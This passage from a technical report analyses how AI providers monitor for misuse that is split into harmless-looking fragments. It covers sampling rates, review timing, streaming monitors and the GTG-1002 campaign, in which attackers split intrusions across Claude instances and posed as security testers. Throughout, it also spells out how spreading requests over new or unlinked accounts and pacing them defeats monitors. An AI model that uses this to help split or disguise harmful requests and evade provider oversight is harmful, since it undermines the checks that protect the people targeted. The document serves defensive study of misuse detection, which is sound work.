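| Separate exchanges | 18% | 0.1% |
| Whole accounts, campaign on 1 account | 1% | 1% |
| Whole accounts, campaign on 5 accounts | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole accounts, campaign on 10 accounts | 9.6% | 0.4% |
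| Whole accounts, campaign on 20 accounts | 18% | 0.1% |

If 20 fragments are split evenly across five accounts, the provider has five chances to draw an account that contains four fragments. If they are split across 20 accounts, each account contains only one fragment, so sampling accounts no longer has an advantage over sampling exchanges.

The provider can choose which accounts to review with a hash function, which turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. If the numbers run from 0 to 9,999, reviewing accounts with numbers below 100 gives a 1% sample. The provider's chat service, coding agent and programming interface can all select the same accounts without exchanging lists, if they use the same account identifiers.

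*Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation* (Duffield and Grossglauser, 2001) introduced a method of this kind to trace packets through a network. Every router applies the same hash to a packet's contents, so the packet is sampled on every link it crosses or on none. If each router sampled at random instead, an operator would rarely see the same packet twice and couldn't reconstruct its path. The hash leaves out fields that routers change, such as the count of remaining hops. A misuse monitor also needs a stable input, such as the account number, because the text differs from fragment to fragment.

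With a permanent hash, 99% of accounts would never enter the sample. To rotate the sample, the provider can add a secret value to each account's identifier before hashing it and change that value every month. If the value changed daily, the sample would probably capture only part of a slow campaign, since an account in today's sample probably wouldn't be in tomorrow's.

The provider can also hash the identifier of a cluster of similar requests, or of a payment card that several accounts share. If the system has linked all 20 fragments correctly, a 1% sample of clusters has a 1% chance of containing the whole campaign, however many accounts the campaign uses. The reviewer must also read the harmless requests in the cluster, and the workload is less predictable because clusters vary greatly in size.

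Sampling whole accounts makes prevalence estimates less precise because exchanges from one account resemble one another. For accounts with n exchanges each, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between exchanges from the same account. With ten exchanges per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the provider must review nearly twice as many exchanges for the same precision.

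Sampling an account doesn't make it look suspicious. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests through other accounts. The relay sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. A 1% sample of accounts would include about 54 of them, but each would be less active than the average account at the reference provider.

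### Sampling where misuse is more likely

A provider can give exchanges with high risk scores a greater chance of review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest does this. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that items with low scores can still be selected. In three policy areas, adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times at the same reviewing cost.

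The gain for decomposed misuse would be smaller. Suppose the reference provider takes half of its million daily reviews from the 5.5 million exchanges with the highest scores and half from the other 94.5 million. The sampling rates are 1 in 11 and 1 in 189. If an openly harmful exchange has a 90% chance of being in the high-scoring group, its chance of review rises from 1% to about 8%. If a fragment has only a 10% chance of being in that group, its chance of review rises from 1% to 1.4%. The chance of reviewing at least one of a campaign's 20 fragments would then rise from 18% to 24%, assuming that the scores are independent.

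Oversampling new accounts may help more with campaigns that keep opening them. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million active accounts are less than a week old, and the provider takes half of its 100,000 account reviews from that group. It reviews 25% of new accounts but only 0.5% of older ones. If a campaign uses 20 new accounts for one fragment each, the sample contains at least three fragments 91% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the provider reviewed 1% of all accounts at random.

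Those fragments would still be spread among half a million exchanges from new accounts, so the provider would also have to link them. Oversampling also halves the review of established accounts, including stolen ones, and subjects many harmless new users to extra review. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which accounts campaigns come from, and the provider can learn that only if it keeps sampling older accounts too.

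### Reading the full history after a hit

Reading an account's full history after every suspicious find makes sampling much more useful. The sampled fragment then only has to look odd enough to justify a closer look. If this happens with probability g, and the full reading identifies a campaign with probability r, the chance of catching a campaign on one account is:

P(caught) = r × (1 − (1 − sg)^m)

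Suppose a judge follows up 30% of the fragments it reads and 1% of the harmless exchanges, and the full reading identifies 90% of campaigns. If a campaign has 20 fragments and the provider samples 1% of exchanges, the provider catches the campaign 5.2% of the time, about fifty times the chance that the sample itself contains three fragments.

The judge would follow up about 10,000 exchanges a day. If each history contains 300,000 tokens, the judge would read another 3 billion tokens a day. With a judge as large as the served model, this would add 3% to the reference provider's overhead. If the full readings wrongly flagged 1% of harmless histories, there would be about 100 false alarms for every five campaigns caught. For a campaign with one fragment per account, the provider would have to follow up linked accounts or clusters instead.

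In sample-and-hold, one of the methods that Mai and colleagues tested, a router that samples a packet then records every later packet in the same flow. The router can't recover earlier packets, but an AI provider can read earlier text if it has kept it. According to Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring documentation, Google logs all prompts and responses for models it designates as "Advanced AI" and keeps them for up to 30 days, although some approved projects are exempt.

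### Estimating how common misuse is

A sample that favours risky exchanges overstates how common misuse is unless the provider corrects for the favouring. It does so by counting each harmful find as one divided by its sampling probability:

estimated number of harmful exchanges = Σ 1 / (sampling probability of each harmful find)

In the example with a high-scoring group, each harmful exchange found in that group represents 11 exchanges, and each one found elsewhere represents 189. Suppose reviewers recognise every fragment they see and find 18 in the high-scoring group and 10 in the rest. The estimate is then 18 × 11 + 10 × 189 = 2,088 harmful exchanges a day, close to the true 2,000. Treating all 28 as if they came from a plain 1% sample would give an estimate of 2,800.

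The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 1,180 either way, mostly because the ten low-scoring finds have such large weights. A uniform sample of the same size would have a margin of about 880. Risk weighting therefore makes this estimate less precise, although it increases the number of finds. It would improve an estimate of openly harmful exchanges, because most of those have high scores.

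Dobi and colleagues show in a simulation that weighting the sample by risk score helps, but that a provider can weight it too heavily. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because rare violations with low scores then counted for too much. When they made the score less accurate, the estimate remained nearly unbiased but became less precise.

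Unfinished reviews can also cause bias. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) warns that teams often review the highest-scoring items first, so the unreviewed items mostly have low scores. The provider can correct for this by calculating the harmful share of reviewed items in each score group and multiplying it by the group's size. This works if the unreviewed items in a group resemble the reviewed ones.

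Reviewers' mistakes are a larger problem when misuse is very rare. If the true harmful share is θ, a reviewer with recall r and a false positive rate f will measure:

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

At the reference provider, θ is 0.002%. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange would flag about 500 harmless exchanges in a uniform sample of a million, along with at most 20 real fragments. The measured share of fragments would be up to 26 times the true share.

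Solving the equation for θ corrects for these mistakes in principle:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

However, the provider would have to know f very precisely. Measuring a rate of 0.05% with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points takes about 5 million exchanges known to be harmless. Having people check the roughly 520 flagged exchanges is more practical and takes about 17 hours at two minutes each.

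Checking the flags removes false positives but doesn't recover missed fragments. If reviewers recognise 5% of the fragments they see in isolation, the estimate will be about a twentieth of the true number, and the provider can't correct it without knowing the recognition rate. To estimate how much decomposed misuse there is, the provider should therefore sample whole accounts or clusters and show reviewers the history.

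Dobi and colleagues keep measurement separate from enforcement, so their labels trigger no action against anyone. An AI provider that found a weapons campaign in its sample would have to act on it. The provider could still keep its estimate sound by counting the sampled fragment at its original sampling probability and leaving out any other fragments it finds by following up, because those weren't selected at random.

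### When the sample contains no misuse

Finding no misuse in n random reviews doesn't show that there is none. If the true share is p, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is a 95% upper limit. If the fifty human reviewers at the reference provider found nothing in 12,000 random exchanges, the limit would be 0.025%, or 25,000 harmful exchanges a day. That result would also be consistent with a true number of 2,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 reviews without a find, or about twelve and a half days of work. If reviewers recognise only a share d of fragments, the limit becomes 3/(nd), or 0.5% for 12,000 reviews and 5% recognition.

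Meta publishes upper limits for violations that are too rare on Facebook and Instagram to estimate precisely. In its example, a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda means that no more than 4 in every 10,000 views contained it. By the 3/n rule, setting that limit would require 7,500 random reviews that found no violations. Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement.

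### What providers say about their sampling

No AI provider appears to have published the share of customer traffic it samples for misuse review. Microsoft says flagged prompts and completions "might be sampled for review", but gives no rate. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan use of the Gemini API, and manual checks follow when a project is consistently suspicious. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system with no human review of inputs or outputs.

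The nearest published figure is a 0.2% sampling rate for one monitored part of Anthropic's systems, which a post on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) attributes to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The figure appears to concern the behaviour of Anthropic's own AI agents rather than misuse by customers. At that rate, a sample would contain at least one fragment from about 4% of 20-fragment campaigns, and three or more from about one such campaign in 110,000.

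Other published numbers measure different things. Anthropic gave outside research teams samples of about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026 to study how people use Claude. The samples excluded business and API customers. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic is unmonitored, but that figure covers only the company's own use.

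Raising the sampling rate also doesn't help with traffic that never reaches the sampling system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. A sampling system with the same gap would have missed those exchanges at any sampling rate.

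Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the retained logs, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). People then audited 62 high-risk conversations that weren't part of authorised testing, and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. The 3/n rule doesn't give an upper limit on the misuse rate across all 133 million exchanges, because the 62 conversations weren't a random sample. How reassuring the result is depends on how much misuse the scan could detect.

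## Blocking a request or reviewing it afterwards

When a sampled review finds a campaign, the user usually already has the answers. A provider can prevent this with a blocking review, which must finish before the user receives the answer or its next part. An after-the-fact review runs once the user has the answer, so it adds no delay, but it can only affect what the provider does next.

### The path of one request

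In this example, a message and the earlier conversation total 1,000 tokens, and the reply is 300 tokens. *ADTGuard* (2026), which tests a monitor that scores replies during generation, reports timings for a prompt of this length. Without the monitor, the first token appeared after 104 milliseconds and each later one took about 19 milliseconds, so the full reply would take 5.7 seconds. The table shows where a provider could check this exchange.

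| When the check runs | Delay the user notices | What the monitor can read | What the user already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prefill | The whole check | The request, the conversation and the account's record | Earlier answers |
| Alongside prefill | Only the time beyond prefill | The same | Earlier answers |
| During streaming, with a held-back buffer | One short piece of text and its check | Also the reply so far | Earlier answers and the released part of this one |
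| After generation, before delivery | About 5.6 seconds, plus the check | Also the complete reply | Earlier answers |
| After delivery | None | The same | Earlier answers and this one |
| In a later batch | None | Also later requests and other accounts | Every answer sent before the batch finishes |

A check that runs after the model has replied can examine the reply as well as the request. This matters because the same question about a chemical can get a vague reply or a detailed one, and a monitor can't predict which from the request alone.

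Checking before prefill saves the compute needed to answer blocked requests. But if the provider blocks 0.05% of traffic, this saves only about 0.05% of serving compute, while every user waits for the check. Checking this early therefore mainly suits quick lookups, such as whether the provider has suspended the account. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), however, places three gates before the served model starts and a fourth after it, which can withhold the finished reply.

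### Hiding a check behind prefill

The user can't see any of the reply until prefill ends. If the provider starts a check at the same moment as prefill, on separate hardware, the delay is:

visible delay = max(0, check time − prefill time)

*Protect* (2025) reports that its monitor took a median of 65 milliseconds to label a text, which would fit within the 104 milliseconds above. With a 128-token prompt, however, the first token in the ADTGuard tests appeared after 25 milliseconds, so the same check would add 40 milliseconds. Caching the earlier conversation also shortens prefill, which leaves less time to run a check without adding delay.

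Monitoring can use extra compute without delaying the reply. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies models that work on encrypted requests, the monitors ran in parallel on a second chip. They added no delay because each finished before the 200-token reply did, but they used the second chip's memory and computing time.

Monitors that have to return a decision within prefill output very little text. Protect's monitor outputs its label before its explanation, so the provider can act without waiting for the explanation. The monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token, allow or block. It reuses cached instructions to meet a target of under 100 milliseconds per call at the 90th percentile, excluding network and application time.

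It also reads at most 4,096 tokens. A ten-exchange conversation at the reference provider has 10,000 tokens, so this latency doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the whole conversation to find a decomposed task. Such a monitor could still be fast if it kept its own cache and processed only the newest exchange.

### Checking a reply as it streams

A provider can check a reply without holding all of it back by generating the text into a hidden buffer and releasing it piece by piece. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this one sentence at a time. The monitor checks each sentence while the model generates the next, so a check adds delay only if it takes longer than generating the next sentence.

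The delay estimates come from replaying recorded replies, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing generation for every check added 576 milliseconds to the reply, while overlapping the checks with generation added 36, for checking the last piece. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished a piece in about 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the monitor could check one, and the delay with overlapping rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

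These figures measure when the reply ends, but buffering also delays its start, because the user sees nothing until the model has finished the first sentence and the monitor has checked it. At 40 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 250 milliseconds to write, so with the monitor's check, the first words appear about 260 milliseconds later than without a buffer.

SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of harmless replies at some point. At that rate, the reference provider would interrupt over 7 million harmless replies a day. The true number would probably be lower, because some of the test sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The monitor reads only the user's question and the reply so far, so it can detect a reply that is harmful in itself but not one that is harmful only in combination with earlier answers.

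Other monitors score every token. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes 22.2 milliseconds per step for one reply and 23.7 for 64 replies at once on an Nvidia H100 chip. Dividing 23.7 by 64 gives a compute time of 0.37 milliseconds per token, which the paper also reports. At that rate, if the reference provider's model generates 300 tokens per exchange, scoring them all would take about 128 H100s at average load.

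Each reply still gets a new score only every 23.7 milliseconds, so the 0.37 milliseconds doesn't measure the delay. A model that writes a token every 19 milliseconds would get ahead of the monitor, and a 300-token reply would finish about 1.5 seconds late. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore divides the monitor's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is above 1, the user receives text at roughly the monitor's pace. The same monitor may keep up easily with a large, slow model but fall behind a small one. *HaloGuard 2.0* leaves out a software optimization that should make its steps considerably faster for a single reply.

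ADTGuard added about 2.3 milliseconds (12%) per token, so a 1,024-token reply took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. Someone reading along would hardly notice, because the text still arrived at almost 50 tokens per second, but a program that needs the complete output would be delayed by the full 2.4 seconds. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 127 milliseconds, including the monitor's first decision, instead of 104.

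Even a small monitor inside the served model can slow prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. *PGuard* (2026) attributes most of its overhead to this phase. A simple running average of risk has to be updated one token at a time, so PGuard computes the averages for whole chunks in parallel. It also transfers scores in the background so that the transfer doesn't delay the reply.

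### Reusing the machinery of speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft module predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass and keeps the correct ones. The draft module uses its own key-value cache of the conversation to make these predictions.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, use that module as a monitor. They add between one and five learned vectors to the end of the text, run the draft module on them and turn its output into a score. The module's cache already covers the text, so the monitor doesn't have to process it again. The extra work for a text of n tokens is:

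extra work = O(k·n·d + k·d²)

Here k is the number of added vectors and d is the length of the model's internal vectors. One score takes less compute than generating another token, because the draft module is a single layer and the full model has dozens. Several monitors can share the cache, and Zhang and colleagues put the compute for each additional one at under 1%. These figures come from counting operations, so they don't measure how long a busy server would take.

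The monitor reads only tokens that the full model has accepted, and the system then discards the monitor's temporary results, so generation continues as before. *SafeSpec* (2026) instead puts the check inside the decoding loop, where the full model evaluates the drafted tokens for safety and quality in the same pass.

When Zhang and colleagues hid personal information in documents of up to 2,048 tokens, a probe that averages over the whole text classified 72% correctly, while Speculative Probing got all 100 test documents right. This result is encouraging for finding a fragment in a long conversation, though an address or phone number is much easier to recognise than a question that serves a hidden purpose.

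Results on harmful prompts were weaker. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the best version correctly classified 78.2% of prompts in a test where half were harmful. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78.1%, and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.3%. Faulty labels partly explain these scores, since one prompt labelled unsafe only asks whether Joe Biden is an idiot. Even so, a monitor with this accuracy could serve at most as a screen. It also needs thousands of labelled examples for each kind of harm. The monitor did worse with a draft module that developers had added to a finished model than with modules trained together with the model.

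### Delays that only some requests show

A cascade's slow second stage leaves the median delay unchanged and raises only the higher percentiles, and the escalation rate determines which ones. If a screen escalates 5.5% of requests to a blocking check that takes one second, the 95th and 99th percentiles rise by about a second. At 0.5%, only percentiles above 99.5 rise. Persona Guardrail's target at the 90th percentile doesn't limit the delay for the slowest tenth of calls.

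People send many requests, so even if few requests are delayed, many people may experience a delay. At a 5.5% escalation rate, 43% of accounts that send ten requests a day would get at least one slow reply on a given day, if escalations were independent. In practice, chemists and security testers would get most of the slow replies.

### Answers that can't be recalled

A slow check on a single harmful answer fails completely if the user gets the answer first. With a decomposed task, a late verdict may still be worth something, because the provider can refuse the fragments that haven't arrived yet. The number that gets through in the meantime is:

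fragments released during review = sending rate × review delay

If fragments arrive at five an hour, the system releases five more during a one-hour review. The number released during a review can't exceed the number left in the campaign. In the table, a 20-fragment campaign triggers a review at its fifth fragment, which leaves 15.

| Pace of the campaign | One-minute review | One-hour review | 24-hour review |
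|---|---|---|---|
| 120 an hour (an automated run of ten minutes) | 2 more | All 15 | All 15 |
| 5 an hour | 0.1 more | 5 more | All 15 |
| 1 a day | Almost none | 0.04 more | 1 more |

An hour's delay does no harm with the slowest campaign, but it is too long to stop the fastest, an automated run that ends seven and a half minutes after the flag. An automated judge could finish in time to stop part of that run, but a human reviewer who has to open the account's history probably couldn't.

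The delay includes time in the queue. The fifty reviewers considered earlier can check 12,000 flags a day. If the monitor raises 12,500, the backlog grows by 500 a day and the wait by about an hour a day, so after a month a new flag waits about 30 hours. Reviewers can reduce the damage by first checking the accounts that send requests fastest, since those accounts receive the most responses during each hour of delay.

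The harm a late verdict prevents also depends on when the first alarm comes. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, detected gradually escalating attacks at turn 4.8 of 11.6 on average, slowly drifting ones at turn 11.7 of 20.6, and mixtures of the two at turn 4.2 of 6.4, which left between 34% and 59% of the conversation. In the escalating attacks, the openly harmful request came at turns 9 to 12, so the alarm preceded nearly all the harm. A decomposed task may never include an openly harmful request, and the user could have half of the useful answers by the same point.

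### Blocking the reply that completes the task

If the earlier answers in a campaign are useless without one more, a provider can let them through and still prevent the harm by withholding the last one. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor built to find that reply.

After the served model has written a reply, TurnGate reads it together with the whole conversation before the user receives anything. It then passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. The turn it looks for is:

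t* = the first turn at which the delivered answers and the new reply are together sufficient for the harmful goal

Harmless conversations have no such turn. The turn also depends on what the model writes, because two users can ask the same questions and only one may receive the missing detail.

To train it, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions. A separate evaluator marked the turn at which the answers became sufficient for the goal. The researchers generated 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones that used the same technical vocabulary. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the correct decision for each turn, then used reinforcement learning to reward a block at the marked turn and penalize blocks that came too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

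Of the harmful conversations about goals it hadn't seen, TurnGate blocked 41.4% at exactly the marked turn and 40.9% earlier, and missed 17.7%. It had missed 37.9% before the reinforcement learning. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8%, and Chen and colleagues' prompts-only monitor, running on GPT-5.2, missed 41.2%.

TurnGate also blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations. These were unusually hard to tell from attacks, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower, but chemists and security staff might be blocked about this often. Training the same model on a single label for each whole conversation reduced the misses to 8.9% but raised the share of harmless conversations blocked to 39%.

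When the attacker could react to blocks and try other questions, it achieved 26% of its goals after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. TurnGate also did worse outside the field it was trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%.

Shen and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible because the monitor is small. That is reasonable for the check itself, but a chat service that normally streams its replies would also have to hold each one until it was complete. In the example at the start, the user would wait 5.7 seconds for the first word instead of 0.1 seconds. A provider could limit this delay to conversations that a monitor using less compute has already flagged as suspicious.

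TurnGate's sufficiency criterion also depends on the monitor having all the delivered answers. If half of them are in another conversation, the reply that completes the set looks like an ordinary early step unless the provider gives the monitor a record of the other half.

### Making the next request wait

A hybrid design delivers each answer at once, reviews it in the background and uses the result to decide what happens to the account's next request. If the review is still running when that request arrives, the request waits. The delay is:

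visible delay = max(0, review time − time until the next request)

When a system spends ten seconds reviewing each answer before it handles the next request, someone who takes 30 seconds to read the answer and type a new question won't notice the delay, but a program that sends its next request immediately will wait the full ten seconds each time. This design therefore most slows automated campaigns, which ordinary after-the-fact review is least able to stop.

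Holding an account's next request until the previous answer has been reviewed limits the number of unreviewed answers to one per account, however fast the account sends requests. The hold has to apply to the whole account, because someone with ten conversations open could otherwise receive ten answers before the first review ended. It does not stop a campaign that uses each account only once, because there is no second request to hold.

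*THRD* (2026) describes a simple version for single conversations, in which a model evaluates each reply after the user has received it and the result counts towards the decision on the next turn. *THRD* justifies the delay by arguing that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation but shows where the conversation is heading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several turns, similarly suggests updating a risk estimate as related turns arrive and escalating once it crosses a threshold.

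Holding a request for review works only if the review is quick. A provider can't reasonably freeze a harmless account for an hour until someone can review a flag. An automated judge could decide within seconds whether to release the request, refuse it, or restrict the account until a human reviewer is free.

OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner both to block outputs and to review them afterwards. For images and video, its step-by-step checks can block an unsafe output in real time. Elsewhere, OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously, so that users get quick answers and the company can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. OpenAI doesn't specify whether intervening means cutting off the reply, holding the next request or acting on the account. These options would let very different amounts of a misuse campaign through.

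### When a check interrupts legitimate work

Wrongly blocking a chat reply deprives the user of one answer, but wrongly stopping an agent can disrupt hours of work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its additional checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

Pausing a task limits the loss from a false alarm because the agent can continue afterwards. OpenAI has a monitor for unauthorized actions by Astra itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, the task stops.

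Asking the user to approve an action makes sense when the model may have exceeded its instructions. It wouldn't work as a check on misuse, because the user may be the person misusing the model. When a misuse monitor pauses an agent, a judge or a reviewer has to decide whether the agent can continue, and the user has to wait for that decision.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that was detected after it had begun. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

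The group's software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing login details and extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the overall attack and combined results from different sessions, so the instances lacked the wider context. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, which would explain many of the requests.

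Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and says the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection. This is consistent with a monitor that accumulates evidence, although Anthropic doesn't describe the mechanism. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came before detection.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it had mapped the whole operation, which reduced what the group could do in the meantime. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests per second. At two per second, an account left open for another hour could send 7,200 more requests.

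Individual intrusions took hours. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A review that finished within an hour could have interrupted either, but a daily batch review would usually have come too late.

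Detecting misuse after an intrusion can still reduce the harm in ways that blocking further requests can't. Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A company that learns its passwords were stolen can change them and remove the intruder's access, even though it can't recover the copied data. Anthropic also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks and better methods for investigating large distributed operations.

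## What no monitor can infer when accounts cannot be linked

Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 operation by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown and colleagues. A provider can do this only if something in its records connects the sessions. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues examined what a monitor can still achieve without such a connection.

A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tie together, and an access coalition is whoever combines the answers. The analysis depends on this difference because one coalition can spread its requests over many groups.

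### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose three accounts with no visible connection each send one request. The first asks which scams target the elderly, the second how to gain a stranger's trust, and the third how to express empathy. A fraudster might control all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to a bank employee, a new care worker and someone with a grieving friend, none of whom ever meet. If the wording, timing and account details are the same, the provider has identical records in both cases.

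A monitor given identical records makes identical decisions, or makes each decision with the same probability if it is partly random. If it stops the fraud by refusing C in the first world, it also refuses the person with the grieving friend in the second.

More compute doesn't help a monitor determine whether accounts it cannot link belong to one person or several. Embeddings, summaries, activation probes and a judge's reasoning all use the same records, so they can't add a fact that the records lack. A filter on the model's replies has the same limit because the model would write the same replies in either case.

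A provider could still stop the fraud by refusing A, B and C to everyone. The argument rules out only a monitor that refuses the fraudster but still answers harmless users. The practical question is therefore how many harmless users a provider has to refuse.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

To find the lowest possible cost, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal defender with unlimited compute and the complete history of requests. The defender knows exactly which groups are linkable and what each answer would contribute to every harmful task on a fixed list, but it doesn't know who combines the answers.

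Blocking one necessary fragment is enough to stop a campaign. For each harmful task, the ideal defender therefore picks the fragment that the fewest harmless users request. Let D be the number of harmless requests for these fragments, added up over all tasks, and B the number of wrongful refusals that the provider accepts. If the attacker gets one attempt and looks exactly like the harmless users, the lowest achievable success rate is:

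attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The defender reaches this rate by refusing every request for the chosen fragments with probability B/D, and otherwise refusing none.

The researchers' dataset has 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same fragments. Stopping every task means refusing 1,998 of the harmless requests (D), or 17.5%. If refusals are limited to 1% of the harmless requests, or about 114, the attacker still succeeds 94% of the time. Stopping only the easiest quarter of the tasks requires refusing 2.2% of them.

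The provider can refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests if they come from recognisable, lasting groups. Suppose a security firm's staff ask for the same kind of code every month from the same accounts. The provider can refuse the chosen fragments to groups it hasn't seen and allow them to established ones. If the attacker's requests come from new groups, the ideal defender can stop every task while refusing only about 0.8% of the harmless requests in the dataset. If harmless users also arrive through new groups, the provider refuses them as often as it refuses the attacker, and the share of harmless requests refused returns to 17.5%.

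Real traffic presumably lies between these extremes. Across 800 random groupings of the same harmless requests, a rule based on new groups left the attacker with a median success rate of 80% at the 1% limit, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 36% and 91%. The result therefore depended heavily on how the harmless requests were grouped.

If the attacker can retry after a refusal, their success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, even against the ideal defender at any fixed low rate of wrongful refusals.

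### Ten policies on the same tasks

The experiment tests how close realistic monitors come to the ideal. Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic programming tasks for cyberattacks, which they ran only in a local sandbox. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and a local model with its refusals removed couldn't complete it alone. The protected service also had to answer each fragment when it arrived by itself, and automatic tests had to confirm that the combined answers worked. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks with at least ten harmless requests for every fragment.

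The harmless requests ask for the same functions as the attacker's fragments, but in ordinary contexts. The researchers kept a harmless request only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's fragment. They called these matched requests. They also added a separate group of ordinary traffic, mainly from WildChat. A policy was allowed to wrongly refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

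The ten policies were one with no defence, eight that a provider could build, and one with exact information about what each request contributes. The table gives the results for one attempt on 21 tasks reserved for testing.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
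| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online clustering with a judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Neutral ledger with a judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to known fragments | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact ledger (privileged) | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

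None of the ten policies was both effective and within the limits. The best realistic policy that met both limits stopped about one attack in forty. Four others blocked no attacks because the researchers found no useful threshold that met the limits during calibration. With the limit on matched requests raised to 10%, the best realistic policy still let 68% of attacks through.

The exact ledger stopped every attack by recording what all users together had received and refusing any answer that would complete a harmful task. Because it had to decide on each request before seeing later ones, its cost was about 31% higher than that of a defender who knew the whole sequence in advance. It stopped nothing when it kept a separate record for each group of accounts it could link and the attacker used new groups. A reference policy that knew who was combining answers stopped every attack without wrongly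 refusing anyone, so this was the decisive information the ledger lacked.

### What the limits would mean at the reference provider

The two limits apply to different populations. Their combined effect depends on the share of harmless requests that are matched, π:

wrongful refusals = π × share of matched requests refused + (1 − π) × share of ordinary requests refused

If 1% of the reference provider's traffic is matched, the limits allow wrongful refusals of 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, or 0.505% overall. That is about 505,000 wrongful refusals a day, including 495,000 ordinary requests, and about ten times the 50,000 flags from a monitor with a 0.05% flag rate. Even if a policy that used this full allowance stopped all 2,000 harmful fragments, only about one refusal in 250 would be correct. The experiment's limits are therefore generous to the defender by the standards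 of real traffic.

The same formula can make a harsh policy look mild. At these shares, the exact ledger would wrongly refuse about 223,000 requests a day, less than half of what the two limits allow together. But all of those refusals would fall on people with matched requests, and more than a fifth of those matched requests would be refused. Sun and colleagues report the two rates separately for this reason. A provider that considered only the total might accept such a policy. No real monitor recognises fragments as reliably as the exact ledger does.

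### Why online clustering still helped

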